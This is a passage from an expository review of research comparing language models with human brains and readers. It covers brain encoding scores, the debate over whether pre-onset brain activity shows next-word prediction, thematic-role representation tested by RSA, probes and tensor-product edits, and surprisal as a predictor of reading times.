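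*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (2024) argues for caution. A model that closely resembled the brain would predict brain activity, so a failure to predict it would count against the resemblance, but success doesn't establish the resemblance. A next-word predictor could fit the brain well even if the brain doesn't perform next-word prediction, because the features that produce the fit could be useful for many tasks. A high brain score is strong evidence of resemblance only if a system unlike the brain would be unlikely to achieve one, and a table of blurred ones and zeros achieved a high score with shuffled train-test splits.

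The two positions are mostly about different parts of internal structure, so they conflict less than they seem to. A population code is a kind of representation, and the evidence does favour some overlap in representations, since fixed word vectors predict brain activity in several languages and the directions useful for prediction carry over from one person to another. But "closely parallels" is too strong, because the match involves only a few dozen dimensions out of thousands, and these are not the ones in which the model's activations vary most.

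A brain score does not measure how a network computes its activations. Recurrent networks, left-to-right transformers and bidirectional transformers all score about equally well on the datasets where Hadidi and colleagues compared them. Better recordings could show a larger overlap in representations, but they would not show how the network produced them. To learn whether the overlap matters for how a model works, researchers have to alter the model. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to fit brain recordings badly and found that the models did worse on language tasks.

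## Whether the brain predicts the next word as a model does

Developers train a language model to predict the next word. If a listener's brain did the same, people and models would share a computation as well as some representations. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, concluded that they do, and some later work, such as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), repeats this as fact. The 2022 paper's main evidence is that an encoding model can predict a listener's brain activity from a word the listener has not heard yet. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an encoding model can do the same for systems that cannot predict anything.

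Saying that the brain predicts words can mean that it activates likely words, or some of their features, before they arrive. It can also mean that people learned their language largely by correcting wrong guesses about the next word, as a language model does in training. Or it can mean that the brain computes its predictions as a transformer does, through something like attention and a stack of layers. A brain could anticipate words without having learned language from its wrong guesses, and even if it did learn that way, its mechanism could be quite different from a transformer's.

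### Activity before a word begins

Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a half-hour podcast. They used 1,339 electrodes that doctors had implanted inside the patients' skulls for medical reasons, which gave far more precise timing than fMRI. Other people read the transcript and guessed each next word, 50 people per word. On average 28% of them guessed correctly, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well (r = 0.79). People can therefore predict words when asked to, and the researchers used the recordings to test whether they also do so without being asked.

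The team represented each word by its GloVe vector and fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode at each of 161 time points, from two seconds before the word began to two seconds after. The models predicted neural activity best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, averaged over the 160 left-hemisphere electrodes that responded reliably, but they were already better than chance 800 milliseconds before it. Smoothing the signal could have made activity appear at most 93 milliseconds earlier than it occurred. The published methods describe a random split of the words into training and test sets, though in *Open reviews* Nastase, a co-author, lists the study among those with contiguous splits.

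This looks like prediction because a word's vector identifies the word. If activity half a second before the word varies with that vector, it contains information about which word is coming. The listener has not heard the word yet, so the information seems to come from the listener's own guess. Another result also suggests that listeners predict words. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, the vector of the guessed word predicted activity before onset, and the vector of the spoken word predicted activity after it.

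Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models share three principles: both predict the next word before it begins, both compare the prediction with the actual word to measure surprise, and both represent words in context. For surprise, they found that brain activity about 400 milliseconds after a word began was higher for words to which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability. For context, GPT-2's activations predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, compared with 160 for GloVe. This advantage disappeared when they averaged GPT-2's activations over all occurrences of each word.

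### How neighbouring words produce the same result

Suppose a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes" in a detective story. A researcher gives a regression the vector for "Holmes" and has it predict the listener's brain activity half a second earlier, when the brain is responding to "Sherlock". Because "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock" in the story, the regression can learn to output the usual response to "Sherlock". Its prediction will often be right even if the listener's brain contains no trace of "Holmes" at that point, because the regression can infer the earlier word from the later one, which the researcher supplied.

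In symbols, let x₀ be the vector of a word and x₋₁ the vector of the word before it. Suppose that brain activity y before onset is nothing but a response to the earlier word:

y = B x₋₁ + noise.

If neighbouring words are correlated, the later vector gives a rough estimate of the earlier one, x₋₁ ≈ A x₀. Substituting this gives

y ≈ BA x₀ + noise,

so a regression on x₀ succeeds although x₀ had no part in producing y. It would fail only if neighbouring words were unrelated, which in natural speech they never are. Articles come before nouns, "he" comes before "goes", and "pine" comes before "tree".

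The same reasoning applies to the other signs of prediction. A word is predictable when the preceding words fit with it, so it is also easier to work backwards from a predictable word to the words before it. GPT-2's wrong guesses are no more reliable as evidence, because GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words. The guess will be related to those words whether or not the listener also makes one.

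Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out such explanations. They gave each word a random vector, which identifies the word but contains nothing about its meaning, and left out word pairs that occurred more than once. In another analysis, they removed from each GloVe vector what it shared with the previous word's vector. Activity before word onset was still predictable in each analysis, and they attributed this to the brain's own prediction of the word.

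### Two systems that cannot predict

That inference assumes the corrections work. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested them by running the same analysis on signals that contain the story but cannot predict it. They first replicated the original finding with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. Three people had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, 85,719 words in all. Word vectors predicted brain activity before word onset in all three listeners. Scores were 17%, 25% and 46% higher for predictable words than for unpredictable ones in the part of the pre-onset period where this advantage was significant.

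The team then replaced the brain recordings with two other systems. One was the sequence of word vectors, so the regression had to predict the vectors of earlier words from the vector of a later one. GloVe and random vectors come from a fixed table, so they cannot anticipate upcoming words. The other system was the sound of the speech, described for each word by the energy in eight frequency bands and the overall loudness envelope. Both signatures appeared in both systems. A word's vector predicted the sound that came before the word, and did so better when the word was predictable.

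In a second MEG dataset, 27 people listened to computer-generated speech designed to reduce acoustic cues such as the blending of one word into the next. The advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings, as one would expect if the brain result depends on the stimulus. But each listener heard fewer than 8,000 words, so the brain recordings may have been too noisy to show the advantage.

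The corrections also failed. Leaving out repeated word pairs almost halved the Sherlock Holmes data, to 43,670 words, but random vectors still predicted the preceding sound. The more thorough correction, residualisation, uses a regression to predict each word's vector from the one before and keeps only the remainder. After this, later vectors no longer predicted earlier ones, but the remainders still predicted the preceding sound, and again did so better for predictable words.

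Residualisation fails because it removes only what the two vectors share. The rest of the vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so the regression can relearn that the sound of "Sherlock" tends to come before it. A listener's brain also responds to much in "Sherlock" that its vector leaves out. Because the dependency between the words is part of the language, it reappears in any signal that tracks the language, however carefully the vectors are cleaned. Schönmann and colleagues conclude that a good score before onset leaves open whether the brain or the researchers' regression made the prediction.

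Schönmann and colleagues found the same pattern in the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. In their reply to reviewers, they add that the correlations before word onset were higher for the podcast's sound than those reported for the patients' brains. They propose that brain activity before onset should count as evidence of prediction only if it contains more information about the coming word than the stimulus does. This standard is sensible but hard to meet. Brain recordings are noisy and a description of the sound is not, so a brain that did predict might fail it. Schönmann and colleagues conclude only that this method has not shown that the brain makes predictions.

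### Whether the brain activates the word in advance

If the brain activates a word in advance, an encoding model fitted to the response to the word should also work shortly before the word begins. Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, using recordings from the three Sherlock Holmes listeners and Goldstein's nine patients. An encoding model fitted 300 milliseconds after onset, when scores were highest, worked before onset for at most about 400 milliseconds. It stopped working before onset once the team removed from the earlier activity what it shared with the later activity. Encoding models fitted to the earlier activity itself still worked after this removal, so they cannot have relied on an early copy of the response to the word.

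The best reply comes from a reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, who noted that many theories hold that the brain stores predictions in an abstract or compressed form, perhaps as probabilities over meanings, and converts them when the word arrives. Activity before and after onset would then differ even if the brain were always predicting. Azizpour and colleagues agree that their comparison rules out only predictions that take the same form as the later response to the word, but they point to a second analysis. When they added the next word's vector to the current word's, the score did not rise until about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words came about 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the listener was already hearing the next word by then. They argue that a prediction in any form a linear regression can detect should have raised the score earlier.

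This is a fair answer, but it relies on a null result from a small number of people. It also conflicts with *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023), which used fMRI recordings of 304 people and found that adding future words improved the fit. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the fMRI analysis, which averaged word vectors over 1.5 seconds, may have picked up expectations about the general meaning of a passage rather than about particular words. If so, the brain does anticipate what comes next, but less specifically than GPT-2, which predicts the next token.

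### Useful features from next-word training

Models that predict words better often have higher brain scores, which is another argument for shared prediction. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, offer a different explanation. To predict words well, a network has to pick up parts of speech, topics, who a pronoun refers to and much else. Those features are useful for almost any language task, so a regression can use them to predict brain activity whether or not the brain itself predicts the next word.

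They tested this with fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. They took 97 sets of features from word-vector tables, language models, translation systems and programs that label parts of speech or names. For each set, they measured the brain score and how well the features predicted the next word. The two correlated at 0.847. They then measured how general each set was by compressing it to 20 dimensions, testing how well these predicted the other sets, and ranking the results through pairwise comparisons. Generality correlated with brain scores at 0.864, which is not significantly different from the correlation for next-word prediction.

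As a deliberately absurd comparison, they next measured how well each set predicted the internal features of a program that translates English into German. This also correlated with brain scores, at 0.780. If the first correlation were enough to show that the brain's objective is next-word prediction, this one would show that its objective is translation into German, even though none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

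Antonello and Huth also compared the layers of the smallest GPT-2. Next-word prediction improves almost up to the twelfth and last layer, but the ninth had the highest brain score. A regression on the ninth and twelfth layers together explained no more than the ninth alone. If some part of the brain contained next-word predictions like GPT-2's, adding the last layer should have improved the fit there. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across several models. If next-word prediction accounted for the fit, a layer's surprisal and its brain score should have a rank correlation near −1, but the correlation was −0.53 for fMRI and 0.21 for electrode recordings. The number of independent directions in a layer's activations tracked brain scores more closely, though Yang and colleagues found no such match in their three languages.

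The evidence for general features is also correlational, as Antonello and Huth acknowledge, so it doesn't prove that those features are the cause. They also grant that fMRI may be too slow to detect predictions, and that the brain might predict concepts rather than words, though they argue that proponents of the concept hypothesis need to specify a measurement that could refute it. Still, their results remove the main reason for treating a high brain score as a sign of shared prediction.

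### Evidence that does not use encoding models

Evidence that the brain anticipates words predates language models. When someone reads "The baker put the bread in the piano", the voltage at the scalp dips about 400 milliseconds after "piano" appears. This dip, called the N400, is larger for less expected words. Surprisal predicts its size, and the review *Linguistics and human brain* treats this as support for continuous prediction during comprehension. Electrodes inside the skull have recorded similar effects. Correlations between neighbouring words do not undermine this evidence in the same way, because experimenters can compare words in sentences written for the purpose.

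But the N400 comes after the word, so a small response to "oven" could mean that the brain had already activated the word, or only that the word was easy to fit into the sentence. Either would make the response follow surprisal. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, which recorded 29 people listening to a German audiobook, stresses that the N400 also occurs for predictable words and mainly reflects the integration of meaning. Some psycholinguists reply that if context makes a word easier to process, that already counts as a form of prediction. The brain certainly predicts by that definition, but a system that did nothing until each word arrived could also meet it.

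Azizpour and colleagues describe more direct evidence from experiments by Lin Wang and others. Wang's team used representational similarity analysis on scalp recordings and could tell, just before a highly predictable noun appeared, whether it would name something animate. Integrating the noun cannot explain this activity, because the noun had not yet appeared. The sentences had a one-second pause before the noun, though, which may have encouraged readers to guess when they normally would not. Ordinary conversation provides evidence without such a pause, since people often reply almost immediately, which they could hardly do without foreseeing how the other person's sentence will end.

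Together, these findings make it likely that the brain anticipates at least some words, or some of their features. They do not show that Goldstein and colleagues are right to claim that it constantly predicts each next word.

### Learning from errors and computing like a transformer

The evidence that the brain learns from errors in predicting the next word is much weaker. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* lists learning by error correction among the principles of language models for which researchers have begun to find neural counterparts. A larger response to a surprising word shows that the brain registers the mismatch, but not that it then changes its connections to predict better, let alone that children acquire language mainly this way. Goldstein and colleagues themselves leave this question to future studies and expect the brain to have other learning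 objectives as well. Antonello and Huth suggest that a neural circuit that uses prediction as a learning objective would be strong evidence, but nobody has reported one for language.

Even the proponents do not claim that the brain computes predictions the way a transformer does. Goldstein and colleagues write that sharing the three principles does not imply a similar implementation. Schain and Goldstein (2025), two members of the group, point out in *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* that a transformer processes hundreds or thousands of words at once while the language areas seem to work word by word, though that difference alone does not make the algorithms different.

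A sharper difference is in how surprise arises. During training, software calculates GPT-2's prediction error to adjust its weights. After training, GPT-2 can produce words without calculating how wrong its last prediction was. In the podcast study, researchers calculated its surprise from its probabilities. According to predictive coding, the theory that inspired much of this research, the brain constantly uses such error signals to revise its interpretation of what it hears. If the theory is right, the brain and GPT-2 differ in how they handle prediction error, although this is the step they are supposed to share.

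The brain's predictions may also differ from a model's. Larger models generally predict text better, but their surprisal fits brain recordings worse, according to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025). One recent finding concerns attention, a specific part of the transformer. In *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) report that when the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, responds to a word, its response also reflects the preceding words, and that the weights on those words correlate with a model's attention weights. But any system that gives more weight to relevant words would show some correlation, whether or not it compares queries with keys as a transformer does. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on Schönmann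 and colleagues' study, calls for causal experiments, since no correlation of this kind can establish the mechanism.

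## Who did what to whom in brains and in models

"The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" contain the same words but describe different events. To understand either sentence, a reader has to identify its thematic roles, which are who acted (the agent) and whom the action affected (the patient). Noun order alone doesn't determine these roles, because in "The author was saved by the lawyer" the agent comes last. Fixed word vectors don't encode roles, yet together with sentence length and position they account for most of what GPT2-XL explained in brain responses to the 2021 study's passages. Sentences that differ only in their roles are therefore a better test of whether models and people represent meaning alike.

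Another group had already found that brain scores on those passages depend little on word order. The group fitted an encoding model to GPT2-XL's activations for the original sentences, then ran altered test sentences through GPT2-XL and used the new activations to predict people's responses to the unaltered versions. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.35 with the original sentences, 0.27 with the word order of every sentence reversed, and 0.28 with only the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). It fell to 0.06 with only function words such as "the" and "by".

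The match between GPT2-XL and the brain on these passages thus comes mostly from which content words a sentence contains. However, the group used shuffled splits, so part of each score probably reflects the topic that neighbouring sentences share, which remains even when the words are scrambled. The meaning of ordinary sentences also seldom depends on word order. For example, "beekeeper", "sold" and "honey" suggest only one plausible event in any order. A brain and a model could therefore treat roles quite differently, and such data would not show it.

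### RSA on four sentences

Representational similarity analysis suits this problem because it can compare systems of any kind, as long as each one yields a similarity for every pair of sentences. For two vectors u and v, the usual measure is the cosine,

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (√Σ_i u_i² · √Σ_i v_i²),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Take four sentences:

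- A: The lawyer saved the author.
- B: The author saved the lawyer.
- C: The attorney rescued the writer.
- D: The children painted the fence.

The similarities below are invented. The first model averages the word vectors of each sentence. The second compares the sentences role by role, agent with agent and patient with patient.

| Pair | Averaged word vectors | Role by role | Brain responses |
|---|---|---|---|
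| A and B | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D with A, B or C (three pairs) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Averaging gives A and B the same vector, so their similarity is 1 and both are equally similar to C. The next step is to rank the similarities in each column and correlate the ranks. Over all six pairs, the averaged word vectors correlate with the brain responses at 0.85, because D is unlike the other sentences in both columns. Over the three pairs without D, the correlation is −0.5, because A and B are the most similar pair after averaging but among the least similar in the brain. The role-by-role model correlates at 1 in both cases. A model that ignores roles can therefore score high on a test with many unrelated sentences.

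### 108 sentences in a scanner

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote six sets of 18 sentences with this problem in mind. Each set is built around a base sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add an adjective or a few details of time, place or manner, which changes the words more than the event. Others replace the subject, verb or object, or swap the nouns' roles, so that the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs, of which 918 lie within a set and so share much of their vocabulary.

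The team scanned 39 people and excluded nine for inattention or head movement. The remaining 30, all native English speakers, read each sentence up to four times in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most. For each reader, the team ran the RSA on voxels that responded consistently to repeats of a sentence, and controlled for differences in sentence length.

The simplest model averaged fixed word vectors. For the transformers, the team calculated a correlation for each of five models and took the mean. Two further models encode roles explicitly. One represents each sentence in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), as a graph whose labelled links connect an event to its participants, and measures how much two sentences' graphs overlap. The other, a hybrid, uses GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, to assign the parts of each sentence to eight roles, including verb,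 agent, patient and location. The team averaged the word vectors within each role and compared two sentences role by role, with a weight of 3 for the verb, 2 each for the agent, patient and theme (typically the thing moved), and 0.5 for each remaining role.

Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with activity in the language network, and most differences between models were small. The transformers' correlation was 0.001 higher than that of the averaged word vectors and 0.009 lower than the hybrid's. The AMR graphs had the highest correlation, 0.043 above the hybrid's. The differences between models were much clearer on the 918 matched pairs. The last column below gives each model's correlation with similarity ratings that the team collected from other people online.

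| Model | Brain responses, matched pairs | People's ratings, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| AMR graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid with role labels | 0.070 | 0.698 |

Before the study, the team registered a prediction that the hybrid would do best, followed by the transformers and then the averaged vectors. The prediction did not cover the AMR graphs, whose score did not differ significantly from the hybrid's.

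A negative correlation can arise here without the brain doing the reverse of what the model does, because the sentences in a set that share the most words do not share the most meaning. Swapped sentences share nearly all their words but describe different events, while a sentence with added details has more new words but describes much the same event. If the brain's responses depend on the event, a model that depends on the words will rank many of the pairs in the opposite order. The strongly negative score of the averaged word vectors is therefore evidence that the brain's responses depend on more than the words. The transformers' score, close to zero, suggests that their sentence vectors reflect roles to some extent, but less than the brain's responses do.

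### Doubts about the brain data

The most serious reason for doubt is that people's online similarity ratings had a correlation of about zero with the brain responses on the matched pairs, lower than the hybrid model's. The ratings were consistent, with an estimated reliability of 0.954 when one half of the raters was compared with the other. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared two sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time. That may be right, but if the brain measure is unrelated to how similar people find two sentences, a model that fits it slightly better has not clearly captured their meaning better. The hybrid's correlation of 0.070 is also very small, equivalent to about half a percent of the variance in the ranks.

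The reviews published with *When word order matters* raise the possibility that part of the match is visual. Any two long sentences evoked similar brain activity, whatever they were about. The AMR graphs also matched activity in the visual cortex better than activity in the language network, although the visual cortex presumably responds to how the text looks and not to who did what to whom. The revised version of May 2026 controls for the similarity of responses in the early visual cortex. The models' ranking stayed the same with this control, and the transformers lost more of their correlation than the role-based models did. One reviewer still lists the visual confound as a weakness, because the role-based models' correlations in other brain areas also shrank.

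The same reviewer pointed out that the choice of similarity measure can change the sign of a result. When the team compared the AMR graphs using a different standard method, the graphs' correlation with the brain on the matched pairs went from positive to negative. The team agrees that each correlation describes a model paired with a measure, not the model alone. It declined another request from the reviewer, to analyse the swapped pairs on their own, arguing that the informative comparison is between types of pair and that a subset would have less statistical power. The evidence that swapped sentences drive the result therefore comes from plots of the similarities, not a separate test.

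### Doubts about the models

The five transformers were mostly sentence-embedding models, which developers train or adapt to compress a sentence into one vector, for instance for search. They are not the models people converse with. Fodor and colleagues also examined every layer of Llama 3, a general language model from Meta. On the matched pairs, its first two layers had strongly negative correlations, the next two had slightly positive ones, close to the hybrid's, and all later layers had moderately negative ones. The positive values may have little to do with roles, because similarities in the earliest layers mainly reflected the sentences' length and appearance. Llama 3 therefore supports the general finding, though it is only one model.

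The hybrid model's success shows that labelling the roles helps to match brain responses, but the labels came from GPT-4, which is itself a transformer. GPT-4 also did best when the team simply asked it to rate how similar the sentences were, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the matched pairs, well above the hybrid's 0.698. A transformer can evidently work out who did what to whom and use that information.

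Fodor and colleagues write that their results "do not show that transformers fail to represent syntactic or semantic role information", only that transformers do not combine it into a sentence representation like the brain's. Even this narrower claim depends on a weak brain signal. A reviewer adds that a transformer did best on the full set of pairs, before the team introduced its visual control. The study is good evidence that earlier brain scores did not test sensitivity to roles, but weaker evidence about how the brain encodes them.

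### The same swap inside four language models

Comparing models with people's judgements avoids the noise in brain scans. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) began with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". They tested BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Persimmon (eight billion). They used models without further training on human preferences because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches. For each sentence, they took the activations at the closing full stop or, for BERT, at a special token that summarizes the input.

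In all four models, "the lawyer saved the author" was more similar to "the author saved the lawyer", which has the same grammar but the opposite meaning, than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning. When 117 students rated the same kinds of pairs, they found the passive version more similar. They rated it about as similar to the original as "the attorney rescued the writer", and the swapped version about as dissimilar as a sentence with different words, different grammar and reversed roles. The passive also adds "was" and "by", so some of the models' apparent sensitivity to grammar may be sensitivity to those words.

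Denning and colleagues also trained probes, because a similarity calculated over all the units could miss roles that only a few units encode. Each probe received the difference between the activations for two sentences and was trained to classify whether the two had the same agent and patient. With only actives and passives, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the nouns had changed places and whether "by" appeared. To prevent this, the researchers used 12 constructions, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman". They trained each probe on ten and tested it on the other two.

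Most probes were less than 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Probes of the best layer, which was in GPT-2, did somewhat better on average, but their accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions were held out. Accuracy would not vary so much if the probes had picked up a general code for agents.

Attention heads gave a different result. The researchers could test these only in BERT, because the analysis needed attention in both directions. One of BERT's 144 heads distinguished same from reversed roles with 79% accuracy, and did so about equally well whether the two constructions were similar or very different. In most constructions, that head's attention from the verb was stronger to the agent than to the patient, regardless of which was the grammatical subject.

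A head can track roles even though linear probes find little trace of them in the activations. The head's queries and keys come from the activations, so the activations of the verb and the nouns must together contain role information, even if no single vector contains it in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Present, prominent and used

These findings are compatible because "the model represents roles" can mean three different things. Role information is present if some procedure can recover it from the activations. It is prominent if it strongly affects the overall activation pattern, so that sentences with the same roles have similar patterns and sentences with reversed roles do not. It is used if the model's later processing depends on it, so that changing it changes the output in the corresponding way.

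A sentence vector can encode who did what to whom in a way that barely affects its similarity to other vectors. Suppose a vector has 1,000 numbers, all equal to 1, and swapping the agent and patient changes one of them to −1. The cosine between the two vectors is (999 − 1) / 1,000 = 0.998, so RSA would treat the sentences as nearly identical. But a probe that read that one number would recover the roles perfectly, and the model's next layer could do the same.

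RSA measures how prominent information is in a representation, and probes test whether it is present. Only interventions can establish that a model uses the information in a particular representation. The scanner study and the first experiment of Denning and colleagues both used RSA, so they show that roles are less prominent in the models' sentence vectors than in people's responses or judgements. GPT-4's accurate ratings show that it must use role information somewhere, but not where or in what form.

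A difference in prominence between a brain scan and a model may also partly reflect where neurons lie, which has no counterpart in a list of model activations. Each voxel in the 7-tesla study was a cube 1.6 millimetres wide, containing many thousands of neurons. If neurons that respond to agents and neurons that respond to patients were evenly mixed, a voxel's signal would hardly change when the roles were reversed, however much the brain relied on those neurons. If they formed separate clusters, the change would be easy to see.

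Some evidence indicates that the human brain represents thematic roles, or who did what to whom, and uses them. Denning and colleagues cite experiments by Frankland and Greene and by Wang and others in which linear classifiers recovered these roles from brain activity. They also cite Caramazza and Miceli's report of a selective impairment in assigning roles, which suggests that this step can fail while other parts of sentence processing survive.

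### Larger models, and a test of use

Word prediction seems to be enough for models to learn some role information. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small transformers on Wikipedia and froze their layers. They then trained a linear readout and the input vectors for the tokens to pick out the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" The frozen models scored 36% to 45% for overlap with the correct answer, depending on size, compared with 24% to 26% for models whose layers kept their random starting values. Training the whole model on the task raised this to between 45% and 66%. The sentences came from natural text, where the answer can often be guessed from plausibility, so this is an easier test than the one with lawyers and authors.

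A study of much larger models helps explain why the probes at the full stop did so badly. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, examined seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from only a model's activations at the full stop. For sentences like "The captain helped the baker", the reconstruction was perfect in every model and layer they tried, including which noun came first. With more varied grammar, the activations reflected the order of the words better than their grammatical positions. So the activations at the full stop contain the information needed to identify the roles, but the roles still have to be worked out from it. Identifying the agent requires knowing both which noun came first and whether the sentence is passive, and a linear probe that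 must cope with unfamiliar constructions can't easily combine the two.

McCoy and colleagues propose that the models combine words with positions in a particular way, called a tensor product representation. Each word has a vector f and each position a vector r. The product f ⊗ r multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and the activations are approximately

W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

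where W and b are a fixed table and list of numbers that convert the sum into the model's own format. For example, let "lawyer" be (2, 1) and "author" (1, 3), and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1). Then "The lawyer saved the author" gives (2, 1, 1, 3) for its two nouns, and "The author saved the lawyer" gives (1, 3, 2, 1). Adding the word vectors without positions would give (3, 4) for both.

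The team then tested whether GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, uses such a code. They replaced the model's activations for the variable parts of the input, at every layer, with values calculated from the formula. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They also edited single parts of the code. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" attached to the object and added the vector for "polite" attached to the subject. GPT-OSS continued as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way had the intended effect 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was about 90%.

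Changing a word usually required editing only that word's own activations. Changing a position worked much less well unless the team also edited other tokens' activations, so sentence structure is spread over many tokens. This is another reason to doubt conclusions about roles drawn from a single sentence vector.

The edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical positions, but weaker evidence about agents and patients, because the input sentences had active main clauses, in which the subject is normally the agent. The researchers did not check whether the same internal code marks the lawyer in both "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author was saved by the lawyer". They also chose the possible positions in advance and ran these tests on one model.

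A model can also encode information without using it. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), a model that reads about several people keeps the current person's attributes in one set of directions and the previous person's in another. A linear probe can recover facts from both sets. The model uses both to answer "Who came after Alice in the story?", but only the current person's set to answer questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?" A researcher relying only on the probe would overestimate what the model can use to answer the second question. The limitation may be temporary. Open models performed near chance on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where one word is the object of two verbs with different subjects, while recent frontier models parsed them correctly.

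None of this establishes that people combine words and roles as GPT-OSS does. Cognitive scientists first proposed tensor products as a way for a neural network to represent structure, and McCoy and colleagues note one suggestive parallel between people and models. People appear to remember the positions of letters in a word by counting from both ends, and a scheme that does the same fitted the models' activations for lists of words. But this scheme contains all the information in a left-to-right count, so it would fit equally well if the models counted only from the left. Comparable evidence about people would require changing one role in a reader's brain activity and checking whether the reader then reported a different event, which no current method can do.

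## Reading times and misleading sentences

Timing can distinguish two systems that give the same outputs, such as the two Fibonacci programs. Psychologists have long timed people reading word by word, and a language model's probabilities predict where they slow down. But larger models, which predict text better, predict reading times worse. Standard models also greatly underestimate how long people take to read sentences whose grammar misleads them. Both failures have led researchers to look at what happens inside a model before it outputs a probability.

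### What slow reading measures

A word's surprisal, in bits, is

surprisal(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding words).

Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has a surprisal of 6 bits. If each bit added 4 milliseconds to reading time (an invented figure), the less likely word would take 12 milliseconds longer to read.

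Slow reading is evidence about processing because an experimenter can keep a word the same and change only what comes before it. If people read "stamp" faster after "She mailed the letter without a" than after "She had forgotten the", the extra time must come from relating the word to its context, because the word itself is the same. Readers must also have begun to use the context before moving on to the next word. The delay does not show what the extra work is, or whether readers had "stamp" in mind before they saw it.

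Researchers measure reading times in several ways. In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal each word. Eye trackers record first-pass gaze duration, which is how long the eyes rest on a word before first leaving it, and go-past time, which also includes any glances back before the eyes move on. In the Maze task, the reader chooses between the real next word and an implausible one, so each word takes longer and requires more thought. A regression then predicts the time spent on each word from the length, frequency and surprisal of that word and the two before it, because difficulty often spills over onto later words. The usual score is the gain in log-likelihood, which measures how much more probable the observed times become when the regression includes surprisal.

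Language models supply a probability for every word, including probabilities too small to measure by asking any practical number of volunteers to guess the next word. These small probabilities matter because surprisal depends on ratios, as Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*. The step from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should matter as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.99.

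Levy showed that surprisal also measures how much a word changes a reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader assigns a probability to every possible analysis T of the whole sentence. A new word w rules out the analyses that don't fit it, and the others keep their relative sizes, so the probability of each is divided by P(w). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between new and old beliefs, is

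Σ_T P_new(T) log [P_new(T) / P_old(T)].

For every surviving analysis the ratio in brackets is 1/P(w), so the whole sum is log [1/P(w)], which is the surprisal.

This result limits what reading times can reveal about internal structure. In the theory, the reader's beliefs about grammar and meaning affect the effort of reading a word only through that word's probability. Any system that assigns the same probabilities as the reader does will predict the same reading times, whatever its internal structure, so a good fit is at most evidence of weak equivalence. A bad fit is more informative because it implies either that the model's probabilities differ from the reader's or that reading involves more than surprisal.

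### Better at text, worse at readers

Until about 2022, researchers generally found that the better a model predicted text, the better it predicted reading times. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found the reverse in 17 transformers from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters (learned numbers). The study used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In each family and on both datasets, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and the predictions got worse with every increase in size.

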